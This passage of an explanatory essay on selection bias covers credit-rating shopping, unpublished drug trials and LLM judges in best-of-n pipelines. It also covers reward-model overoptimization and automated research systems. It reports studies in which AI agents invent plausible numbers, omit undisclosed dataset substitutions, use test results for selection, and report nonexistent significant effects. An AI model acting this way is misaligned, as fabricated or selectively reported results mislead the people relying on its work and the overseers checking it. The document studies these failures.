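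Researchers may never settle how much each cause contributes, because nobody learns what an unbuilt railway would have cost. But if an AI pipeline keeps its rejected drafts, researchers can check them against the facts and see whether the errors were one-sided before the evaluator chose.

### Shopping for credit ratings

A company that sells bonds can choose a flattering report directly, whereas the Swedish government gets a flattering forecast through its choice of project.

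Credit-rating agencies such as Moody's and S&P assess how risky a bond is. Since the early 1970s, the companies that issue bonds, rather than investors, have generally paid for the ratings. An issuer can ask an agency for a private "shadow rating" and pay to have it published only if it is good enough. If it isn't, the issuer can try another agency.

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, model this market with honest agencies. Each rating equals the asset's true payoff plus a random error that averages zero. The issuer can buy one shadow rating, look at it, decide whether to buy a second, and then publish both, one or neither. Investors take the published ratings at face value and bid for the asset.

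The issuer has some reason to publish both ratings, because two ratings leave investors less uncertain than one, and cautious investors pay more for a less uncertain asset. But hiding a low rating makes the asset look more valuable. If the two agencies nearly agree, the issuer gains little by hiding the lower rating, and one who has paid for both may well publish both. If they disagree widely, the issuer does better by publishing only the higher one.

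Suppose an issuer always obtains two ratings and publishes only the higher. On average, the published rating will exceed the truth by 0.56 standard deviations of the agencies' errors. If an asset is harder to rate, so that the standard deviation of the errors is twice as large, the bias will also be twice as large. In Skreta and Veldkamp's full model, the bias also tends to grow with the errors, until ratings are so unreliable that investors mostly ignore them. Issuers then stop paying for ratings, and the bias disappears.

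Adding agencies makes the problem worse, or at best leaves it unchanged. With four ratings to choose from instead of two, the published one would exceed the truth by 1.03 standard deviations. A regulator who licenses new agencies in the hope that competition will improve ratings may only give issuers more chances to get one that is too high. Competition could also make shadow ratings cheaper, which would encourage issuers to collect more of them.

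Issuers may even prefer assets that are hard to rate. If issuers had to publish every rating they obtained, noise in the ratings would only deter investors. When they can choose which ratings to publish, noise also gives them a wider spread to choose from, and in some cases this gain outweighs the loss.

Skreta and Veldkamp use the model to explain why inflated ratings became a concern shortly before the 2008 financial crisis, although issuers had been paying for ratings for over thirty years. Traditional bonds were simple, so agencies agreed about them. Then banks began selling large amounts of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from pools of loans. Sales of one main type rose from under $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006. Investors had learned to trust ratings on simple bonds and did not discount ratings on the new securities. The model depends on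 this trust, because investors who knew that issuers shopped for ratings could treat a missing rating as bad news.

The evidence for this account is only suggestive. Complex securities defaulted more often than simple corporate bonds with the same rating, as the model predicts. The same would have happened if the agencies had inflated ratings to win business, or if all of them had underestimated how many mortgages could fail together. In a summary for CEPR, a network of economists, Skreta and Veldkamp say that all of these probably played some part.

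One remedy is to have investors commission the ratings. An investor deciding how much to bid has no reason to seek out flattering ratings or ignore unflattering ones. Pension funds and banks whose rules allow them to buy only highly rated assets are a partial exception, because they might welcome an inflated rating that lets them buy. But they still want to pay no more than the asset is worth, so they bid according to everything they know. This limits the effect on prices in Skreta and Veldkamp's model.

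The disadvantage of having investors pay for ratings is that they may buy too few. An investor can avoid paying and still learn something from the market price, which reflects what better-informed bidders know. The cost of producing a rating is also mostly fixed, so each investor pays little when many share it, but a lone buyer has to bear all of it. The market can therefore get stuck with no ratings, even for an asset whose issuer would have paid to inform everyone. Skreta and Veldkamp think that biased ratings may be better than none. They expect the shortage to be milder when the buyers are large institutions, which can afford a rating on their own.

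Forcing issuers to publish every shadow rating would also remove the bias in the model. But in practice, an issuer can get informal advice that doesn't count as a rating, or change the asset slightly so that the bad rating no longer applies to it.

### Antidepressant trials and silent analysts

Infrastructure researchers can't see the outcomes of rejected projects, and outsiders seldom see shadow ratings. The clearest measurement of selection comes from medicine, where researchers could read the unpublished reports.

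Drug companies that want to sell a medicine in the United States must submit their trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including those never published in a journal. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials with the journal articles about them. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, 37 of which were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a way that, in the researchers' opinion, conveyed a positive result, and three were published as negative.

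A doctor who read every published article would have found 51 trials, 48 of them apparently successful. The published results made the drugs look about a third more effective than the FDA's data did. The counts let readers separate the effect of leaving trials out from that of presenting them favourably.

| Trials | Positive | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All trials, as the FDA judged them | 38 of 74 | 51% |
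| Published trials, as the FDA judged them | 37 of 51 | 73% |
| Published trials, as the journals presented them | 48 of 51 | 94% |

Leaving trials out raised the apparent success rate from 51% to 73%. Favourable presentation raised it further to 94%, so each contributed about half of the increase. The omissions would have misled doctors even if every published article had matched the FDA's judgement.

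Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Someone may well have buried bad results on purpose, but the missing trials would have distorted the evidence even if the people who ran them were honest. Rejections by journal editors who simply found negative results dull would have had the same effect on readers.

Reports can also be missing because nobody wrote them. Stock analysts choose which companies to cover, and in *Self-Selection and Analyst Coverage*, McNichols and O'Brien (1997) found that analysts tended to start covering companies they viewed favourably and to drop those they viewed unfavourably. An investor who averages the published recommendations will therefore get an overly favourable view, even if every analyst sincerely believes what they publish.

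### When people learn what gets through

The 11 trials that were published in a favourable form differ from the 22 that went unpublished, because somebody wrote or edited the articles about them and presumably knew that a success is easier to publish and better for sales. Once people know which reports are selected, they can change what they write, and their reports may no longer be honest.

Analysts can be tempted to be optimistic because it helps their careers. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) followed about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerage firms between 1983 and 2000. Accurate forecasters were more likely to move to a prestigious firm, but among equally accurate analysts, the more optimistic ones were also more likely to move up. For analysts covering companies whose shares their own firm had helped to sell, accuracy mattered less and optimism mattered more.

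An ambitious analyst who noticed this pattern would have had good reason to inflate forecasts. The pattern alone doesn't prove that anyone did, because brokerages may have promoted people who were already optimistic. The best-known firms would then fill up with optimists, and their research would become more optimistic even if every analyst wrote exactly what they thought. Eliasson suspects something similar in infrastructure, where unusually optimistic people may be more likely to become project managers and lobbyists. Developers can have a comparable effect on a language model by training it on outputs that an evaluator preferred.

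Selection and incentives often work together, but either can mislead readers on its own. Skreta and Veldkamp warn that dealing with only one is unlikely to be enough. A regulator could stop ratings shopping by giving every bond to a single agency, but that agency could still inflate its ratings if its income depended on pleasing issuers. If the regulator instead made every agency honest but let issuers choose which ratings to publish, the published ratings would still be too high. This second case resembles a pipeline whose writers are not given the rubric.

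Governments in Britain, Denmark and elsewhere use reference class forecasting, which adjusts an estimate according to how similar projects turned out. A British rail project needs 40% added to its estimated cost to have an even chance of staying within budget, according to Flyvbjerg's figures. This adjustment can make budgets more realistic whether the overruns come from lying, optimism or selection. But adding the same percentage to every rail project leaves their ranking unchanged, so it doesn't help a government choose between them.

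The case for penalties depends much more on the cause. Flyvbjerg and Bester want to reward forecasters who get their estimates right and punish those who don't. This makes sense if forecasters lie. If they are honest, the penalties will fall mainly on those whose errors happened to make a project look good, because those errors helped to get it built. Other forecasters may have been just as wrong in the opposite direction, but their projects were rejected, so nobody will find out. Honest forecasters would then have a reason to pad their estimates, which would give the government less accurate information about every proposal.

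## What happens when an AI judge picks which output is delivered?

Researchers can run the programs that a coding pipeline rejects as well as the one it delivers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, did this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming exercises. It then accepted or rejected each program based on the problem and the code, without seeing a reference solution. If it accepted several programs for a problem, the pipeline delivered one of them at random. Hidden unit tests, which run a program on inputs with known correct outputs, then showed whether the delivered program worked.

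The unit tests were a held-out check because they played no part in the choice. The writer received no feedback from the judge, so the wrong programs were ordinary mistakes rather than attempts to get past the judge.

With one candidate per problem, the judge approved about 47% of the delivered programs, while the true pass rate was 27%, a gap of 20 percentage points. With 16 candidates, it approved about 88%, while the true pass rate was 29%, a gap of 58.8 points (95% confidence interval 51 to 67). At least two thirds of the programs it approved with 16 candidates were therefore wrong. When Zhou repeated the experiment with newly written programs, the gap averaged about 55 points.

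This judge only accepts or rejects, so choosing among 16 candidates works like a retry loop with 16 attempts. A random pick from the accepted programs is as likely to be right as the first accepted one. As in the retry loops described earlier, the extra candidates mostly replaced rejections with wrong answers that the judge accepted.

Selection hardly improved the programs, even though the judge approved about 88% of the right programs and 45% of the wrong ones in a test on single programs. If every problem had produced the same mix of right and wrong programs, selecting with this judge would have raised the pass rate from 30% to about 46%. The model probably solved some problems nearly every time and others almost never. If so, the judge could often tell a solved problem from an unsolved one, but this doesn't help it choose among 16 programs for the same problem.

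### Other judges and other instructions

Zhou also had other models judge the same 1,920 programs, some of the models under both strict and lenient instructions. The table shows the gap with 16 candidates, in percentage points. A negative figure means the judge approved fewer of the delivered programs than actually worked.

| Judge | Strict instructions | Lenient instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (the writer) | 58.8 | not tested |
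| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 | not tested |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52.2 | 63.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −10.6 | 72.2 |
| Ministral-3-8B | −9.4 | 15.5 |

A larger judge from the same family narrowed the gap, but Gemma, an even larger model from another developer, did almost as badly as the writer. Llama's result changed by 83 points on the same programs when the instructions changed. When judging single programs, it had accepted 10% of the correct ones and none of the wrong ones under a strict prompt, but 97% of the correct ones and 92% of the wrong ones under a more lenient prompt. A developer whose strict judge rejects nearly everything may well loosen the prompt, which would make this judge approve nearly everything.

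Most of Llama's 72-point gap doesn't come from selection, because a judge that accepts 92% of wrong programs would have a large gap even with one candidate. The effect of selection is clearest with the original judge, whose gap grew from 20 to 58.8 points.

The problem also appeared in mathematics. Ministral-3-8B wrote 16 answers to each of 30 problems from AIME 2024, an American competition, and judged its own answers under strict instructions. The gap with 16 candidates was 34.8 points, although the same model had been too harsh under strict instructions when it judged code. The maths result is less certain, because 21% of the answers were unfinished and 32% had no readable final answer. Among the 300 answers without either fault, the judge's approval rate exceeded the share that were correct by 14 points under strict instructions and 29 under lenient ones, before any selection.

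### Why the gap depends on the error rate

Zhou derives an upper limit on the gap. Let a be the share of delivered outputs that are right, f the judge's false-positive rate, and m the share of right outputs that the judge rejects. The judge's approval rate is then

p = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

and the gap between approval and truth is

p − a = (1 − a)f − am.

Since f cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed the error rate, 1 − a. In the coding experiment, 29% of the delivered programs were correct when the judge picked from 16 candidates, so the gap could be at most 71 percentage points. The observed gap was 83% of that maximum.

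The gap between a judge's approval rate and the answers' accuracy is limited because an approval rate can't exceed 100%, but the actual gap can be much smaller than that limit. On difficult maths problems that a somewhat larger model, Qwen3-4B, answered correctly 64% of the time, Zhou found a gap of only 8.6 percentage points for single answers, against a limit of 36. The gap came much closer to the limit when Zhou trained a model on its own judgements.

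If a pipeline's writer is right 95% of the time, the gap can be at most five points, even with a terrible judge. The best models of late 2026 would solve far more of these 120 problems than Qwen3-1.7B did, so they would leave less room for false approval. But people also give stronger models harder work, and there is more room for false approval again when a task is near the limit of what the model can do.

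### Good scores, poor choices

Developers usually test a judge before relying on it, often by checking how well its scores agree with reference scores across many outputs. Landesberg (2026) explains in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* how a judge can do reasonably well on this test and still choose badly.

The main experiment used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores that came with the data. The correlation was 0.47 across all the answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. When GPT-5 chose one of the four answers, it achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared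 with 25% for a random pick.

The overall correlation is higher because 81% of the variation in the reference scores lies between prompts. Some prompts are easy and get four good answers, while others get four poor ones. A judge can agree with the reference about which prompts got good answers without being able to rank the four answers to any one prompt. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied in two thirds of comparisons.

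If the two scales are comparable, these figures also imply that an answer the judge scored ten points higher than another answer to the same prompt was on average only about four points better.

A test with easy comparisons can hide a judge's weakness at choosing among reasonable answers. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each set, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the possible improvement that the judge achieved rose from 21% to 67%, though the judge was no better at choosing among the four reasonable answers. Adjusting the scores to match the reference more closely on average didn't help either, because an adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order doesn't change which answer wins.

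Some judges chose much better than others. Landesberg tested five on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Correlation across all answers | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

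Asking a judge to compare answers directly can improve its choices, but the benefit may disappear with more candidates. On 7,000 pairs of answers, GPT-5 achieved 21% of the possible improvement when it scored the answers separately and 61% when it compared them directly. In a smaller test with four answers, judges did worse when they compared every pair than when they scored each answer separately. GPT-5 fell from 80% to 69% on 40 prompts, and GPT-4.1-mini from 26% to 12% on 100 prompts. GPT-5's 80% with separate scores is far above its 21% on the 7,000 pairs, so results from one set of prompts may be a poor guide to results on another.

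Most pipelines choose among several answers from one model, which are often close in quality. Landesberg tested this kind of selection on 24 prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The overall correlation was fairly high, at 0.70, but the judge's choices achieved only 2% of the possible improvement. The sample is too small for a reliable estimate.

*Time to REFLECT*, which planted faults in research agents' work, also found that judges do worse with more candidates. In one test, the judge had to score the sound version above each of four to seven faulty versions instead of just one. Accuracy dropped more when the judge assessed the whole research process than when it assessed only the final report.

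A judge will inevitably pick the sound version less often as faulty versions are added, because each one is another chance for a rival to score too high. If a judge preferred the sound version in half of all pairs, and its errors were independent, it would rank that version above all five rivals only about 3% of the time. Developers who test a judge only on pairs are therefore testing it on an easier task than selecting from many candidates in a pipeline.

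The judges also struggled with fabricated or omitted evidence in the researcher's reasoning. Even the best of the 14 judges preferred the sound version in only 38% of these cases. Such a judge gives a pipeline little protection against a candidate that looks stronger because it leaves something out.

### Selecting for persuasion

In the experiments so far, the judge was supposed to reward quality. Other researchers have deliberately selected for something else and checked whether this reduced accuracy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had models try to change British adults' minds about political issues through conversation. They trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would shift a person's opinion. In one experiment, a Llama model wrote at least 12 possible replies at every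 turn, and the reward model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues list this method under "post-training", but it was selection because the model that wrote the replies stayed the same. Across a small and a large Llama model, selection increased the average shift in opinion by 2.32 points on a 100-point scale and reduced the share of factual claims rated accurate by 2.22 percentage points. When they instead trained the same models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, accuracy rose by 4.89 percentage points and persuasion hardly changed. Selecting for persuasion and training on persuasive examples can therefore affect accuracy in opposite ways.

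The reward model apparently didn't favour false claims as such. When the researchers told the large Llama model to use made-up information in a separate condition, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. Persuasive replies tended to contain more factual claims, and selection added about one claim per conversation. Across the study, the models and instructions that produced the most claims also tended to be less accurate. An evaluator can therefore reward a harmless feature, such as a high number of factual claims, and still select replies with more errors.

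The loss of accuracy was small. Selection had less effect on the persuasiveness of stronger commercial models, adding only 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models give more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to choose from.

None of these replies was written with innocent intent, because every model was instructed to persuade. But the instructions were the same with and without selection, so the difference in accuracy came from which replies were selected.

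### Selecting for approval

An older study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), tested how selecting for human approval affects sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to tell people what they want to hear. A preference model predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. The researchers used the one that had helped train Claude 2, both for best-of-n selection and for further training. Optimizing more strongly for the preference model's predictions increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

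For comparison, the experiment also used a second evaluator, which was the same preference model with a conversation added to its input in which the user explicitly asked for truthful answers. Best-of-n selection delivered less truthful answers with the ordinary version than with this one, so the difference came from what the evaluator rewarded.

Sharma and colleagues traced part of the problem to the human choices the preference model is trained to predict. In 15,000 comparisons, agreement with the user's views was one of the better predictors of which answer people preferred, though truthfulness also predicted their preferences. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

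*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined this explanation with three sets of human preferences, including the one Sharma and colleagues used. The preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, and ties were common. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. So people don't consistently prefer flattery. A reward model trained on their choices may still favour agreement on some subjects, and choosing from many candidates would amplify even a mild preference.

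*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the 2022 study mentioned earlier, examined how far such a preference can be pushed. It also tested both selection and training. Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then selected outputs by the smaller models' scores and measured the larger model's score, which they treated as the true one.

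The true score first rose and then fell as n increased. For best-of-n, it followed the formula

R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

In the formula, d measures how far selection has moved the delivered outputs away from the model's usual ones, while α and β depend on the evaluator. The true score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level when d is twice that. If an evaluator worked best with 16 candidates, for example, the formula implies that its choices from about 4,200 would be no better than random. The researchers fitted the formula to results with up to 1,000 candidates, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000.

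Normally distributed random error can't explain the fall in quality, because it would slow the rise but not reverse it. The smaller reward models must have made worse errors, such as giving high scores to unusual outputs that the larger model scored low. But the "true" score came from the larger model, so the experiment measured how the smaller models' scores diverged from the larger one's, not whether the delivered outputs were false.

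### When selection raises accuracy

Selection by an AI judge can also make the delivered outputs more accurate, even without an outside check. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, tested this on claims about how changes to a small neural network affect its performance. They could check any claim exactly against a published table of results for every network design in the set. Of 1,740 possible claims, 198 were true.

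In each run, Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafted 30 claims and then chose ten in a separate call. It was told to keep claims it thought likely but expected other models to doubt. Of the chosen claims, 83% were true, compared with 79% when the same model simply wrote ten.

Yang and Shi were mainly interested in claims that are true and unexpected. They scored each claim 1 if it was true and 0 if it was false, then subtracted the calibrated probability that a panel of other models had assigned to it. They call the total "excess truth". Having Sonnet choose ten claims from 30 raised excess truth by 1.77 per run compared with writing ten claims directly. The ten that Sonnet chose had an excess truth of 2.87, compared with 1.32 for ten picked at random from the same 30, so the choice itself accounted for most of the gain.

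The gain depends heavily on a few claims that came up in many runs. Removing the ten claims that contributed most almost eliminated it in the main comparison. Sonnet also did not clearly follow its own rule. When asked separately how likely each claim was, it rated 27% of the claims it had kept as at least 55% likely, compared with 45% of those it had discarded. The selection worked on this task, but it may not work elsewhere because nobody can say exactly what it selected for.

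The same study also has an example of the opposite result. An optimiser repeatedly revised the instructions for generating claims and kept the versions that an AI judge scored highest for novelty and quality. The judge's ratings rose, but the share of true claims fell by 46% to 68% across three models and two sets of data. The winning instructions told the models to avoid two types of claim that experts would find obvious, and these were the types most often true. The models generating the claims received these instructions, so this wasn't selection among outputs alone. But the researchers used similar methods to find both procedures, which shows how much the criterion matters.

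Selecting for persuasion can also help if both sides do it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about stories they had not read. In one setup, two AI debaters who had read the story argued for different answers. In another, a single AI consultant argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. The models wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and a preference model picked the one most likely to convince the judge.

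An AI judge's answers became more accurate as selection made the debaters more persuasive, but less accurate as it made the consultants more persuasive, because consultants arguing for the wrong answer gained more from selection than those arguing for the right one. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate between highly persuasive debaters, 78% after talking to a highly persuasive consultant, and 60% with no help.

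Even the consultant left people better informed on average, partly because it could quote passages that the software checked against the story. Debaters also had an opponent who could point out what they had omitted. When a pipeline delivers only the winning report, the reader has no opponent to point out omissions and often can't check the sources. These results come from older models on a reading task, and later models may be better at arguing for a wrong answer.

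### What readers come to believe

Most of these experiments measured whether the delivered output was correct, not whether it misled anyone. An accuracy score can exaggerate the harm from obvious errors and entirely miss the harm from partial truths. A programmer who runs one of Zhou's wrong programs may discover the fault within a minute, while the manager who reads an accurate report about eleven working features could remain misled for weeks.

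Hackenburg and colleagues measured people's beliefs, and selection moved them in the direction the evaluator rewarded. But they asked about political opinions, such as whether the government should adopt a policy, so they couldn't tell whether those beliefs had become less accurate. Khan and colleagues could compare people's conclusions with the right answers, but they told each model which answer to defend.

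A direct test would combine these methods with Zhou's innocent writers. Researchers could have a model write many reports on projects with known results, without telling it how a judge would score them. Some readers would get the report the judge chose, and others would get one picked at random. Both groups would estimate how many features work or when the project will finish. If the judge's choice misleads people, the first group's estimates should err further in the direction the judge rewards, even when every sentence in the reports is true.

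## Do automated research systems select their way to misleading findings?

An automated research system is a pipeline that carries out a study and writes the paper. The user only has to describe a task, such as finding a better way to classify some data. According to Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, most such systems work in four stages: they propose hypotheses, run experiments, write a paper and review it. AI conferences and workshops accepted several papers from these systems in 2025, though people had helped with them to varying degrees.

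An automated research system can select at every stage. It may choose which idea to pursue, which datasets to test it on, which experiment to develop further, and which results go into the paper. Luo and colleagues studied two open-source systems that choose between experiments in different ways. Agent Laboratory's evaluator gives each finished experiment a score between 0 and 1, and the system builds on the one with the highest score. The AI Scientist v2 explores a tree of experiments, and its evaluator compares several candidates and picks the most promising to develop or report.

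Many researchers delegate less than this. They ask their own question and have a coding agent write and run the analysis. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 social scientists, found that 20% had adopted such agents by early 2026. These agents can also select, by trying several analyses and reporting only one.

### Choosing by the test results

Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They train a model on the training data, compare versions of it on the validation data, and use the test data once, at the end, to estimate how well the finished model will do on new cases. The test result is a held-out check only if nobody uses it to choose between versions.

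Luo and colleagues examined whether the two systems' evaluators use test results anyway. They invented a classification task about sequences of coloured shapes, so the models could not have seen it in training, and collected 20 research projects on it for each system. From each project they took five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results. They then made a second version of each set, reversing only the test results, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. Each evaluator chose from each set ten times, for 200 trials per condition.

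| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

When the test results were reversed, both systems chose the soundest candidate far less often, and The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst one about half the time. This shows that the evaluators were using the test results to choose. In normal use, the winner's test result will therefore tend to be too high, like the winning estimate among the sixteen cost-cutting proposals.

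The experiment doesn't show how much real papers overstate their results, since a candidate that does worst in training and best on the test would be very unusual. The overstatement depends on the number of candidates and the size of the test. Suppose five methods are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. On a test of 1,000 questions, the best of the five will score about 81.5% on average. On a test of 10,000 questions, the size Luo and colleagues used, it will score about 80.5%. The best of 100 such methods would score about 83% on 1,000 questions. Selecting the best of a few candidates on a large test will therefore hardly mislead anyone, but selecting the best of hundreds on a small test can lead a system to report an improvement that doesn't exist.

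Both systems date from 2025 and ran on models of that period. The AI Scientist v2, for example, wrote its code with OpenAI's o3-mini.

### Homemade data and arbitrary choices

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so that even a perfect method would score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported more than 97% in four of its 20 runs, though it hadn't trained on the test data. In those four runs and one other, it had used only part of the supplied data or made up a new dataset, and some of the papers didn't mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, and neither paper mentioned it.

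According to its logs, Agent Laboratory used a smaller dataset to speed up training or prototyping, which is an ordinary reason. The harm comes from not disclosing the smaller dataset in the paper. Selection can make this worse, because an evaluator that favours high scores will rank a run that scored 100% on homemade data above one that scored 79% on the real data. Luo and colleagues suspect that the systems' internal feedback encourages such shortcuts, but they didn't test this separately.

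They also checked whether the systems reported only flattering metrics, and found no evidence of intentional misuse. They supplied two equally valid measures of accuracy and arranged the data so that one would look worse than the other. With the measures in one order, Agent Laboratory reported only the first measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was less flattering. With the order reversed, it reported both measures in 17 of 20 runs and only the more flattering one in the other three. The AI Scientist v2 reported both in 22 of 40 runs and usually substituted other measures in the rest. These arbitrary choices make papers less reliable, but they don't consistently favour flattering results.

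The AI Scientist v2 favored easy datasets when it could see the best previous score on each one. It made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it couldn't see those scores. A reader who doesn't know that a dataset is easy may take a high score on it as a sign of a good method.

### Sound analyses with opposite conclusions

A research question can usually be analyzed in more than one way. The analyst has to decide which cases to exclude, which other factors to adjust for and which statistical model to use, and experts can reasonably disagree about all of these.

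In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents carry out 4,946 complete analyses across three datasets. Each agent received the data, a hypothesis and a definition of the quantity to estimate, and decided everything else itself. An AI auditor then read the full record of each analysis and passed 3,303, or 67%. It rejected the others for faults such as inventing results or estimating the wrong quantity.

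The analyses that passed still reached opposite conclusions. One hypothesis was that people who watch more television news have a stronger link between their stated ideology and their policy positions. Some sound analyses estimated a positive effect and others a negative one, depending on choices such as how many factors to adjust for and how to combine surveys from different years.

A pipeline that delivers just one sound analysis can therefore mislead its reader. Suppose one sound analysis in ten supports a hypothesis. If the pipeline runs ten and delivers the most supportive, the reader will see support for the hypothesis 65% of the time. With 30 analyses, the figure is 96%. An auditor who checked the delivered analysis would rightly approve it. The reported margin of error wouldn't reveal the selection either, because it usually accounts for chance in the data but not for the analyst's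 choices.

Bertran and colleagues didn't build such a pipeline, so their results show only how much room there is for selection. Their audit did filter the analyses, but it seems to have caused little slant. Among agents not told to seek support for the hypothesis, the share of analyses supporting it was about the same before and after the audit.

Other agents did have such an instruction, and many of their analyses failed the audit. The researchers used five sets of instructions: one was neutral, two described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, and two told the agent to search exhaustively for supportive analyses. The stronger of these last two also told the agent not to disclose this in its report. The auditor rejected 53% of the analyses written under the milder version and 57% under the stronger, compared with 23% under neutral instructions. Agents with the strongest instruction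 supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than the sceptical agents did, depending on the dataset. That gap shows how easily a user can steer an agent, but it isn't evidence about selection among honest outputs. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

Instructions to confirm a result can also lead agents to invent numbers. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), researchers told agents to look for the analysis that came closest to a published result. Agents that had correctly concluded they couldn't complete an analysis then filled the gaps with plausible but wrong numbers, drawing on figures in the published paper.

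All four models that Bertran and colleagues used date from 2025, but newer models' results vary in much the same way. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 test six hypotheses about ten years of trading in a fund that tracks US shares. Whether an agent measured trading volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variation in the estimated trend. For a hypothesis about market efficiency, the choice of how to compute one statistic changed the median estimate from a rise of 1.6% a year to a fall of 0.6%. An evaluator that selected for fast growth could in effect choose the same measure of volume every time, though neither measure is wrong. Written reviews by other AI agents left the disagreement almost unchanged.

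Results also vary between runs with identical settings. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) tried 480 times to have models analyse government appointments in a Canadian province. Most of the completed analyses found no significant relationship between the number of appointments and the rate of reappointment, but a few could have led a reader to conclude that there was one. A pipeline that discarded null results would report only those few.

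The reader may have no way to tell which choices produced a result. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) uses the term "silent decision" for a choice that appears in an agent's code but not in its report.

Running many analyses of the same data and checking that they agree is only a partial safeguard. *NIBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on brain-imaging research, describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 judged a claim to be supported because 94% of its analyses were significant, even though the range of plausible effects it had estimated by resampling the data included zero. The analyses all reused the same participants, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than 94% suggests.

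### Do AI agents p-hack?

Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect, so a single test of a non-existent effect is significant about 5% of the time. P-hacking is analysing data in several ways and reporting an analysis because it came out significant.

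The evidence from early 2026 was fairly reassuring. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (February 2026), Asher and colleagues gave two coding agents the data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. According to Balani and Panda's summary in *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), the agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary instructions, and the agents refused direct requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct. But when the researchers presented the search for such results as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents worked systematically through alternative analyses. The resulting estimates were most inflated where the study design left the most room for choice.

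*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) tested a blunter instruction, to select whichever defensible result best matched the hypothesis. The share of significant estimates in the predicted direction rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for Claude Code and from 23.4% to 24.7% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance. Claude Code's written conclusions moved towards the hypothesis more clearly than its estimates did.

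Balani and Panda tested only the write-up by giving a model a fixed set of statistics to interpret. When they asked neutrally, it drew the wrong conclusion in one of 120 reports. When they told it to be brutally critical, it wrongly cast doubt on a real effect in 29 of 30 reports.

Given a more open request, the newest agents often reported effects that didn't exist. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated a trial of a job-support programme that had no effect. Each dataset had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, including earnings and health, measured at both 6 and 12 months. The researchers asked the agent to report one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a team's next study, explain its choice and discuss the finding's exploratory nature.

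| Model | Datasets in which it reported a significant effect |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |

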